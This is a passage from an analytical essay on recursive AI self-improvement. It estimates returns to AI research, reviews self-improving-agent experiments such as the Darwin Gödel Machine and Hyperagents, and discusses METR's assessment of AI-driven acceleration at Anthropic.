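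The measure of efficiency is just as uncertain. According to Epoch AI, the efficiency of image recognition doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. OpenAI had found that it doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Assuming the same growth in the number of researchers, OpenAI's slower rate would reduce r from 1.4 to about 0.8. For language models, Epoch estimated a doubling time of eight months, with a range of five to 14, and its preliminary analysis suggested that r was at least as high as for image recognition.

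Most of these figures also leave out part of what developers do. Forethought argues that better prompting, fine-tuning and software tools multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities might double r again, because a system that can do new tasks is worth more than a cheaper version of the old one. Forethought therefore estimates that r is between 1 and 4 for AI software. It then lowers this to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers' computing power for experiments has grown every year and would not grow during a software intelligence explosion.

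These adjustments are reasonable in direction, but their sizes are guesses. The two upward adjustments could together quadruple r, a bigger change than going from the lowest to the highest plausible value for image recognition. The final range depends as much on Eth and Davidson's judgement as on the data.

Davidson and colleagues report that Davidson and Houlden (2025) made similar adjustments and estimated r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The next table shows how much the outcome depends on the true value of r within that range. It follows an example from Forethought in which the first doubling after full automation takes one month, and it assumes that researchers never duplicate one another's work.

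| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Gain in efficiency after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | 8 times |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 46 times |
| 1 | the same | 4,096 times |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | infinite after about 9 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long | infinite after about 2.5 months |

Even the low end of the range gives three doublings in a year. Most of that growth comes from the assumption that automation makes the first doubling very fast, and later years would bring far fewer doublings.

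Forethought's estimate of a 50 per cent chance that the software loop accelerates by itself is consistent with these numbers. If r were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.4 and 3.6 on a logarithmic scale, the chance of it exceeding 1 would be 58 per cent. Forethought's 65 per cent estimate for chip technology seems low given an r of 4, presumably because past progress is weak evidence of how close the physical limits are.

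Davidson and colleagues expect the software, chip-technology and chip-production loops to succeed or fail together to some extent. If extra intelligence were of little use in research, for example, all three would be weaker. They therefore put the chance that at least one of the software and chip-technology loops accelerates at 75 per cent, compared with about 83 per cent if the two were independent.

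### Gains that appear only at larger scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that many past gains in efficiency depended on ever larger training runs. Such gains are a poor guide to a software intelligence explosion.

"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" tries to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Its experiments removed improvements one at a time from a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and measured how much more computing power training then required. Most improvements had reduced the computing power needed by less than half. Together, the tested improvements raised training efficiency by a factor of less than ten, and published estimates for the others added less than another factor of ten. The paper could therefore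 account for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

They also found that the improvements overlap. The separate gains from the changes they tested multiply to 21.7 times, but a model with all of the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the older design without them.

Much of the missing gain came from the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, the kind of network it replaced, and found that its advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about eight times as much computing power to reach an easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training compute used in 2017 gave a ratio of about 77. The other gain that depended on scale came from Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing training compute between a larger model and more data. Measured in doublings, these two changes make up 88 per cent of the efficiency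 gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

The rate of progress then depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. Suppose nobody had improved on the Transformer after 2017, but training budgets had kept growing. Algorithms would seem to improve every year relative to the LSTM, but would show no improvement relative to the 2017 Transformer.

The evidence is mixed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, tested whether newer algorithms gained more from extra computing power and found the effect negligible. But it relied on a statistical fit to published models, and newer models are usually also larger, which makes the effects of design and scale hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues varied design and scale separately, which is a better test. But their largest model had only 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), so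 their figures for large models are long extrapolations.

If they are right, the effect on r could be large. A 22,000-fold gain is 14.4 doublings, while a 100-fold gain is 6.6. A field that had stayed at small scale would have achieved fewer than half as many doublings from the same research, so its r would have been less than half as high.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but thinks its effect is small. He guesses that AI companies compare each new model with the previous one, and that computing power grows only a little between the two. In his example, with invented numbers, a company trains its 2026 model with three times the computing power of its 2025 model. The old algorithms would have needed ten times the 2025 amount to match it, so the measured efficiency gain is about 3.3-fold. At the 2025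 scale, the new algorithms would have given a 2.5-fold gain.

Davidson is probably right that this correction is much smaller than the one from a decade of scaling. But in his own example it lowers the growth rate of efficiency, and therefore r, by about a quarter. The central estimate is so close to the threshold that this could change the answer, since an r of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9.

### Is the present loop strong enough?

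*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates r from a broader measure of research input. It counts researchers, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI assistants, and weights the growth of each by its share of spending. Efficiency and research input both seem to have roughly tripled every year, so the paper puts r at 1.

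They then ask whether the loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a model's score rises by one point when its algorithms become about 15 per cent more efficient. If r is 1, research effort must also rise by 15 per cent to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. The loop therefore keeps accelerating if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

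Cunningham and colleagues use the speed-ups that AI engineers report to estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. That would make the loop about 60 per cent as strong as it needs to be, though they think it has been getting stronger.

This result is very sensitive to the estimate of efficiency growth. The table shows the result for other estimates they list, still assuming that research input triples every year.

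| Yearly gain in efficiency | r | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (Gundlach and colleagues, small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (Gundlach and colleagues, largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times (their main estimate) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times (a 2026 estimate for all stages) | 2.1 | 7% |

A gain of 9 per cent per point is already enough under the highest estimate, but under the lowest the loop has less than a quarter of the required strength.

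Research input is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. No company has published what fraction of its research spending goes to such assistants, so Cunningham and colleagues assume the fraction is still small. If it is not, research input is growing faster than they assume and r is lower. In a 2026 research note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

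The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he concludes that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He points to sharply diminishing returns and to the exponentially growing resources that developers need to keep up the present pace. The chart of his result credits a paper from the Elasticity Institute, to which Cunningham and colleagues belong. In their model, if nothing else changed, a loop that weak would mean each point makes research only 1.5 to 3 per cent more productive, instead of 9 per cent.

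Naam says he could be wrong, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, is agnostic and thinks the case rests on many assumptions.

Both calculations describe the loop as it is now, so they are hard to apply to fully automated research, which Naam doubts would cause a runaway explosion. At present, a better model increases only part of the research effort, because people and experiments supply the rest. If AI did all the research, only r would matter in the simple model, and with Cunningham and colleagues' r of 1, the automated loop would be exactly at the threshold. A loop that is several times too weak today could therefore become strong enough through automation alone, if r is above 1 and nothing else holds research back.

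The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reached the opposite conclusion from Naam two months later. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He starts from evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. That evidence bears on how soon automation will arrive, but it does not address Naam's point about the strength of the loop, because research can become much faster without continuing to accelerate.

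### Researchers and computing power grew together

All the estimates for AI software come from short records. The series for image recognition and language models cover only ten or eleven years, during which both the number of researchers and their computing power grew very quickly. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have recently doubled or tripled each year, and the total stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold. Because the two inputs rose together, it is impossible to tell from these records which of them produced the gains.

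Suppose efficiency, researchers and computing power all triple every year. Dividing the growth in efficiency by the growth in researchers gives an r of 1. But suppose research effort depends one third on researchers and two thirds on computing power for experiments. The one-third share is realistic, since an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. Tripling the researchers alone would then raise research effort only 1.44-fold, and r for extra researchers on a fixed stock of chips would be a third. Davidson and colleagues make the same kind of correction when they reduce r for chips from 5 to 3.

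That might be too pessimistic, because better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If each doubling of efficiency lets researchers run twice as many useful experiments on the same chips, the number of experiments grows along with the number of artificial researchers, and r in the example returns to 1. But if a useful experiment has to use as much computing power as a leading model does, r stays at a third, even if smaller models come to need much less.

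Forethought gives some grounds for optimism about small experiments, noting that OpenAI accurately predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Gundlach and colleagues' results raise doubts, because an experimenter who saw only small models would have greatly underestimated the Transformer. Small experiments seem to work well for predicting how a known design will scale, but less well for choosing between designs.

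Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure directly whether researchers can replace computing power. They used changes in the relative prices of the two, since a company that can easily substitute one for the other should buy more of whichever becomes cheaper. They got opposite answers depending on how they specified their model, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. One reason is that nobody knows whether researchers need larger experiments as the leading AI models grow. If they do, a company with ten times as many chips may not be able to run more experiments.

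The division used to estimate r works when efficiency grows at a steady rate. It gives too low a value if companies have recently hired so fast that progress is still catching up. Even a perfect record of steady growth would give the right r only for the conditions in which that growth occurred, because r has to fall as software approaches the best that a given stock of chips allows. Forethought expects that limit to be far above the first systems able to automate AI research, partly because those systems will probably need much more computation for training than a human brain uses between birth and adulthood.

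AI may also run out of the kinds of improvement it is good at finding, and the parts of training it cannot improve would then limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". Anyone estimating r during the spurt would get a high value shortly before progress slowed.

Better evidence would come from changing one input at a time. Davidson wants AI companies to train their newest algorithms with only as much computing power as they used the previous year, which would remove the effect of scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying research teams' labour and computing power, perhaps with AI agents in place of people to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

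## Experiments with AI systems that improve themselves

Researchers can also test the self-improvement loop on a small scale by having an AI system work on AI and recording what each round adds. In these experiments, "self-improvement" can mean several things. The system may optimise something other than itself, such as the program that trains another model. It may rewrite its own tools, instructions and memory while its language model stays the same. Or it may train its successor.

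Any of these can yield a better product, but an intelligence explosion requires changes that also make the system better at finding further changes.

### Systems that optimise something else

In AlphaEvolve, Gemini language models propose programs, automatic tests score them, and later proposals build on earlier ones. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications. This made one component of Gemini's training code 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

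Since Gemini models drive AlphaEvolve, this is a feedback loop, though a very weak one. The figures imply that the component took up about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5 per cent. If every new generation of Gemini cut training time by another 1 per cent, halving it would take 69 generations. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve's own search procedure stayed fixed.

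By May 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) was regularly using AlphaEvolve to help design its next AI chips. AlphaEvolve had also taken two days to find better rules for managing cache memory, a job that used to take people months. Because these gains are in different areas, they don't show whether successive gains are growing or shrinking.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, built a simpler system called autoresearch. According to Fortune (2026), he let a coding agent experiment for two days on the training of a small language model, and it found 20 useful changes in 700 experiments. The agent kept each change that lowered the model's error on text outside its training data and undid the rest. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* reports that, on a somewhat larger model, the 20 changes together cut the time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a saving of 11 per cent.

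A second round cut the training time by a further 8 per cent, to 1.65 hours. The gain shrank slightly, even though Karpathy had told the agent to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible. Two rounds are too few to establish a trend. The error measure and the data stayed fixed, and the small model that became faster to train did none of the research.

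The contest shows how much room for improvement even one narrow problem can have. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026 that together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. On average, each record cut the previous time by a little over 4 per cent. METR warns that training a model with 124 million parameters probably differs greatly from training one with 100 billion or more.

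### Rewriting the software around a fixed model

*Dalek* (2026) describes an early experiment called STOP, in which researchers ran a code-improving program on its own code. The program relied on a language model, which the experiment did not change. The program's average performance rose from round to round when it used GPT-4 but fell when it used weaker models.

The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name from a theoretical design, the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used tests instead. They began with one coding agent, which had a language model and tools for running commands and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the program picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high test scores and few descendants. That agent read its test logs,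 proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The resulting agent joined the archive if it could still edit code.

After about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, which tests the ability to fix problems in real software. The first agent solved 20 per cent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. In rounds 4 and 56, however, ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents. If the program had kept only the highest-scoring agent at each point, it would have lost that line.

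Zhang and colleagues describe a continuing rise but do not report that the gains per round grew. The language model and the rules for choosing parents stayed fixed. In a comparison run where the original agent did all the rewriting, gains tapered off quickly, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at rewriting. But the rewriters in the two runs were soon working on different agents, so the comparison does not isolate rewriting skill.

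*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to an agent that does AI research. In eight days their system, AIDE², tried 99 rewrites of the agent's code and kept seven, which raised the agent's score on a set of research tasks from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The seven successful rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so they became rarer after the first two. Two other runs produced only two and four successful rewrites.

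Counts like these are weak evidence on their own. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculate how many proposals a loop would accept if none were better than the original and the scores differed only by chance. A loop that keeps every new record would accept 4.2 out of 99 proposals on average, mostly in the early rounds. The three AIDE² runs averaged 4.3. The calculation assumes that the errors in the scores are independent, which is unlikely in a real loop, but it shows that a series of accepted changes with rising scores can arise by chance alone. The stronger evidence for AIDE² is that its final agent also beat the starting agent on four benchmarks not used in the selection, including one in weather forecasting.

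However, the engineers' agent wrote all 99 proposals during the main run, and the improved agent never took over the rewriting. The run therefore shows a fixed agent improving another agent.

### Whether the improver gets better

Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies in which researchers call their own system recursively self-improving. In 26 of them, the researchers claim that the improver itself got better, but only four of those 26 compare an earlier and a later improver on the same starting system with the same budget. Without such a test, it is easy to confuse the improver's skill with the condition of the system it is improving. A mediocre editor can improve a rough draft more than a fine editor can improve a polished manuscript. Similarly, the gains from each round of self-improvement can shrink while the improver gets better, or grow while it stays the same.

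One of the four tests comes from MetaRSI, a system with three levels. The lowest level changes a system's data, model and surrounding software, the middle level selects which change to make, and the highest revises the rule for selecting changes (*MetaRSI / RSI2*, 2026).

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, extended the Darwin Gödel Machine by making the improver part of the code that the system can edit. They ran the new system for 100 rounds on predicting which research papers a conference would accept and on designing rewards for training robots. Then they moved the resulting improver to a new field, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems.

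The table shows how these improvers, and the improved AIDE² agent, compared with the ones they might replace.

| Test | Improved improver | Original improver |
|---|---|---|
| MetaRSI, points gained | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| Hyperagents, gain in score after 50 rounds | 0.62 | 0 |
| Hyperagents, final score after 200 rounds | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| AIDE², final grade after 50 rounds | 0.780 | 0.782 |

MetaRSI has the clearest positive result. Its updated improver achieved a 47 per cent larger gain than the original, but this was a single step. If every later update raised the gain by another 47 per cent, the gains would grow exponentially until the benchmark ran out of room. If the advantage halved with each update, to 23.5 per cent and then about 12, the gain would never exceed about 11 points. Researchers can measure Chalmers's proportionality thesis in this form, but they would need several steps to tell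 the two cases apart.

The result of the first Hyperagents test looks dramatic partly because the starting agent answered in the wrong format and scored zero. Still, the original improver made no progress in 50 rounds, while the experienced one had learned habits that were useful in a new field, such as recording which versions had done best and writing itself notes about changes that had gone too far. Chen and colleagues had not counted Hyperagents as a clean test because its transfer experiment moved the improver together with the agent that does the tasks. The 3 November 2026 version of Hyperagents moves the improver alone, and nearly all of the benefit remains.

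In the longer Hyperagents test, both systems could keep rewriting their improvers. The experienced system had a head start, but after 200 rounds it led by only 0.03, which was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues say they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

For AIDE², Srikanth and colleagues had an improved agent do the rewriting and compared it with the engineers' agent. The improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps and the engineers' agent after about 40, but their final grades were almost identical. The researchers ran each version only three times because more runs would have cost too much, and they call the result inconclusive.

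### Training on a model's own output

If an AI system trains its successors only on data from the current model, errors build up. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on the previous one's output. Rare kinds of text disappeared first, and the later models wrote repetitive nonsense.

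To see why, suppose someone measures the heights of 100 people, fits a bell curve with the same variance as the sample, draws 100 new heights from that curve, and repeats the process. Small samples tend to miss the extremes, so the variance falls by an average of 1 per cent each time. After 100 rounds, an average of about 37 per cent remains. But if half of each sample comes from real people, the average variance stays within about 2 per cent of the original, however long the process continues.

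Later experiments with language models had similar results. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that models got worse when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to the real data. Model collapse therefore results from one way of training, which developers can avoid.

Preventing a model from getting worse does not necessarily make it better. To improve, a model needs an outside standard, such as the rules of Go for AlphaGo Zero, and its own judgement can be a poor substitute. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which a model learned from its own judgements of its answers. The model accepted more and more of its answers, but their accuracy stayed the same.

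This limit matters less where answers are easy to check. *MetaRSI / RSI2* surveys 45 recent self-improving systems, 69 per cent of which work towards a target that a machine can check automatically. The limit is most serious in fields where checking an answer requires human judgement or slow experiments.

A few experiments include new models in the loop. In another of the four tests that Chen and colleagues accept, a model competed with its own successor at improving workflows for the same tasks, and the successor did better. In *CoEvoBench* (2026), language models act as researchers that can retrain a model and change the software around it. Gains shrank quickly, and in 25 of the 28 runs that improved on the starting system, the first step brought the largest gain. Only two candidates brought gains late in a run, and in both cases the AI researcher had revised the software and then retrained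 the model to suit it.

### What a flattening curve implies

When a system improves only the software around a fixed model, its gains should eventually flatten, because better software can only bring out what the model is able to do and a benchmark has a maximum score. This should happen whether or not a larger loop, in which the model also improves, would lead to explosive growth.

The Darwin Gödel Machine offers a hint of what happens when the model changes too. Its best agent had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Zhang and colleagues then replaced with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet without rewriting the agent further. The original agent scored 19 per cent with the newer model, no better than before, but the evolved agent's score rose from 50 to 59.5 per cent. Progress that has levelled off with one model can therefore resume with a newer one, as in the two late improvements in *CoEvoBench*.

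This does not show that a loop with new models would keep accelerating. Better software may speed up research only once. For the acceleration to continue, each new model would have to shorten the work on the next one by enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding improvements. Experiments that rewrite software around a fixed model, or train models too small to do research, cannot test whether that happens.

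More computing power would relax some of the limits. It would allow more experiments and larger models, and researchers could repeat tests that are now too noisy to interpret. But if the computing power comes from buying more chips, the resulting growth would not be evidence that the software loop can sustain itself. The time each round takes, which Ord calls the generation time, also increases greatly when the round has to include training a new leading model.

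Accelerating progress in a small experiment would also be weak evidence, because an improver that isn't itself getting better might have reached an easier part of the problem. Chen and colleagues want researchers who claim that improvements compound to repeat the same-start test over several generations, show that the improver's advantage keeps growing, and report the total cost. At the scale of leading models, each generation would need its own expensive training run, so only the companies that build such models could carry out the test.

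## Measured acceleration inside AI companies

Outsiders cannot run that test, but METR has examined the records of one leading developer, Anthropic. It placed a team there, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR received no payment except free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. It did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer them.

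METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most, but not all, of the METR team held this view.

### The index behind the estimate

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Under Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, each extra point represents the same percentage gain in efficiency, so a steady gain in points per year already means that efficiency is growing exponentially. If the number of points gained per year doubles, efficiency doubles in half the time.

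| Basis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95 per cent interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed can move the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 means that a year brought about 13 months of progress at the old pace, while 2.9 means about 35 months.

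METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow before late 2025, which makes any later improvement look larger. The index is good evidence that progress sped up, but weak evidence that it doubled.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If progress is now exactly twice as fast and that share is right, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

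Most of the evidence for that split is secret. Anthropic was allowed to redact anything not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says readers therefore have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

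Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the full case is stronger than the published one. That may be right, since METR estimated a doubling even though parts of the public data suggest a smaller increase. But METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

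### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI automating the work, rather than to more computing power or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

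Anthropic's public estimates rose during 2026. In April it described the speed-up from AI as well short of a doubling. In August its risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version of the report called it plausible that the true factor was above 2, and METR calculated that one indicator in that version implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

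In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his first concern was AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI. In early November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it said in an amended securities filing that it had met it. The company based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

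The policy allows that ground, but it makes the announcement a forecast rather than a second measurement. METR also compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, including the slow stretch, whereas the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained earlier rate. METR's doubling could therefore be correct even if the observed rate falls short of the policy's factor of 2.

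### From more code to more research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from mid-2026, says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, though none can yet design its own successor unaided. It reports that in the second quarter of 2026 contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024.

Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR used a standard economic model to estimate how this affects research output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, their total output rises by a factor of 2.8, the square root of the increase in code.

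The gain in researchers' output hardly depends on how well code substitutes for their other work. If the two are complements, with an elasticity of 0.5, researchers would have spent less of their time coding. To produce eight times as much code, they would have needed AI to make coding 23 times faster, and the time this freed would raise their output 2.75-fold. If the two are good substitutes, with an elasticity of 2, researchers would have spent more of their time coding, so a 4.8-fold speed-up would be enough, and output would rise 2.91-fold.

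The calculation depends much more on how useful the extra code is. In a trial in early 2025, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase is 4.4-fold. Kwa also assumes that AI helps less with the most important code, which lowers the estimate of researchers' output to between 1.8 and 2.1 times its old level.

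Some of the code may also be barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks. Researchers may write more code because coding has become more fun. Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents raised researchers' output about 2.5-fold, but he says that others at METR disagree. If AI-written code were 1.5 times as long as necessary and half of the rest were nearly worthless, the same formula would give only 1.6.

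Research also needs computing power for experiments, so Kwa uses Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that research speed rises as the 0.55 power of researchers' output. The table shows the results of applying both steps to Anthropic's code figures without correcting for quality. The results for the last quarter are Kwa's, and those for the other two quarters are calculated with the same formulas.

| Quarter | Code per contributor, compared with 2021–2024 | Researchers' output | Speed of research |
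|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| Early 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Spring 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |

Code output more than doubled between the first two quarters and then grew by 38 per cent. The percentage growth rate did not rise, although three data points are too few to establish a trend.

Cotra works backward from a doubling of progress to the amount of help researchers must be getting. Larger training runs account for part of the progress in capability, and their growth has not sped up. If they account for half, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, tripling that rate takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine times, then raises the figure to about ten because faster research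 uses up the easy ideas sooner.

In informal Slack polls answered with emoji, Anthropic employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her own figure. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, with reason. In the 2025 trial, developers believed that AI had sped them up by about 20 per cent when it had slowed them down by about as much, though inexperience with the tools partly explains that result. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its coarse answer options and a missing response that the company counted as negative. People who feel faster may also be doing extra tasks that were not worth doing before, so METR (2026) asks separately about speed and value in its own survey.

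On Cotra's assumptions, Kwa's 2.8-fold rise in researchers' output would speed up overall progress by only about a third. Kwa's figure is for coding alone and for an earlier date, so both analyses can be right. But a doubling by October would be hard to explain if AI gave little help outside coding.

### Longer tasks and research judgement

METR's other November result does not depend on Anthropic's records. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in METR's earlier trend. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

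The doubling time in November was 3.6 months, far from the plateau that the two-part logistic model of Ge and colleagues projected after about July 2026. This counts against their model, though the comparison is not exact because METR has changed its set of tasks since they made their fit.

The results were worse on tasks where nobody can check the answer automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is similarly hard to check, because the choice may take months to prove right or wrong. Anthropic's index also consists mostly of tasks with clear answers, so a rise in either measure could overstate how much of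 the research loop AI has taken over.

### Three curves through one doubling

Several different growth curves could produce two years' worth of progress in one year. The table compares three invented examples for the year from October 2025, with entries in months of progress at the old pace.

| Shape | Oct 2025–Apr 2026 | Apr–Oct 2026 | Oct 2026–Apr 2027 | Apr–Oct 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off jump, then the old pace | 6 | 18 | 6 | 6 |
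| Faster exponential | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Super-exponential growth | 9 | 15 | 21 | 27 |

The three curves are easy to tell apart by October 2027, because the second year brings 12, 24 or 48 months' worth of progress, depending on the curve. The two curves without a jump are much harder to separate within the first year. In the super-exponential example, progress averages 1.5 times the old pace in the first half-year and 2.5 times in the second, and METR's interval for the whole year is already wider than that difference.

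The acceleration now looks less likely to have been a one-off jump. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looks only at public models can argue that Anthropic made one leap with its Mythos model in April 2026 and otherwise kept to its old pace. But newer, unreleased models also lie above the old trend, and METR says they make a lasting change more plausible. Including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, an increase too small to show that the pace itself is still rising.

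AI's contribution to research must keep growing even to sustain a faster exponential. Suppose algorithmic efficiency used to triple every year, and each doubling of efficiency halves the percentage growth that the same research effort produces. If AI doubled the effective research effort once and then stopped improving, progress would start at twice the old pace and fall to 1.2 times that pace within a year. To hold the doubled pace, AI would have to triple the research effort every year, on top of the growth that people and chips already supply. A pace that stayed doubled would therefore be evidence of a working feedback loop, but not of an accelerating one. It also would not refute Naam's calculation that the loop is too weak to sustain itself, since people and chips would still supply much of the growth.

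Super-exponential growth can also appear without a feedback loop. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. If one company starts ten times as large as another and grows 3.5-fold a year while the smaller one grows tenfold, their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate changes. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep growing at its own pace once it makes up most of the total.

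### Friction, bottlenecks and better measurements

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI now helps to build AI, but argues in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that friction in large research efforts reduces the gains. Whether that prevents an intelligence explosion depends on how the losses grow. If each new model would make research 50 per cent faster but friction always takes half of the gain, research still speeds up by 25 per cent per model and is about three times as fast after five models. If the gain instead halves with every model, from 50 per cent to 25 to 12.5, research never becomes more than about 2.4 times as fast.

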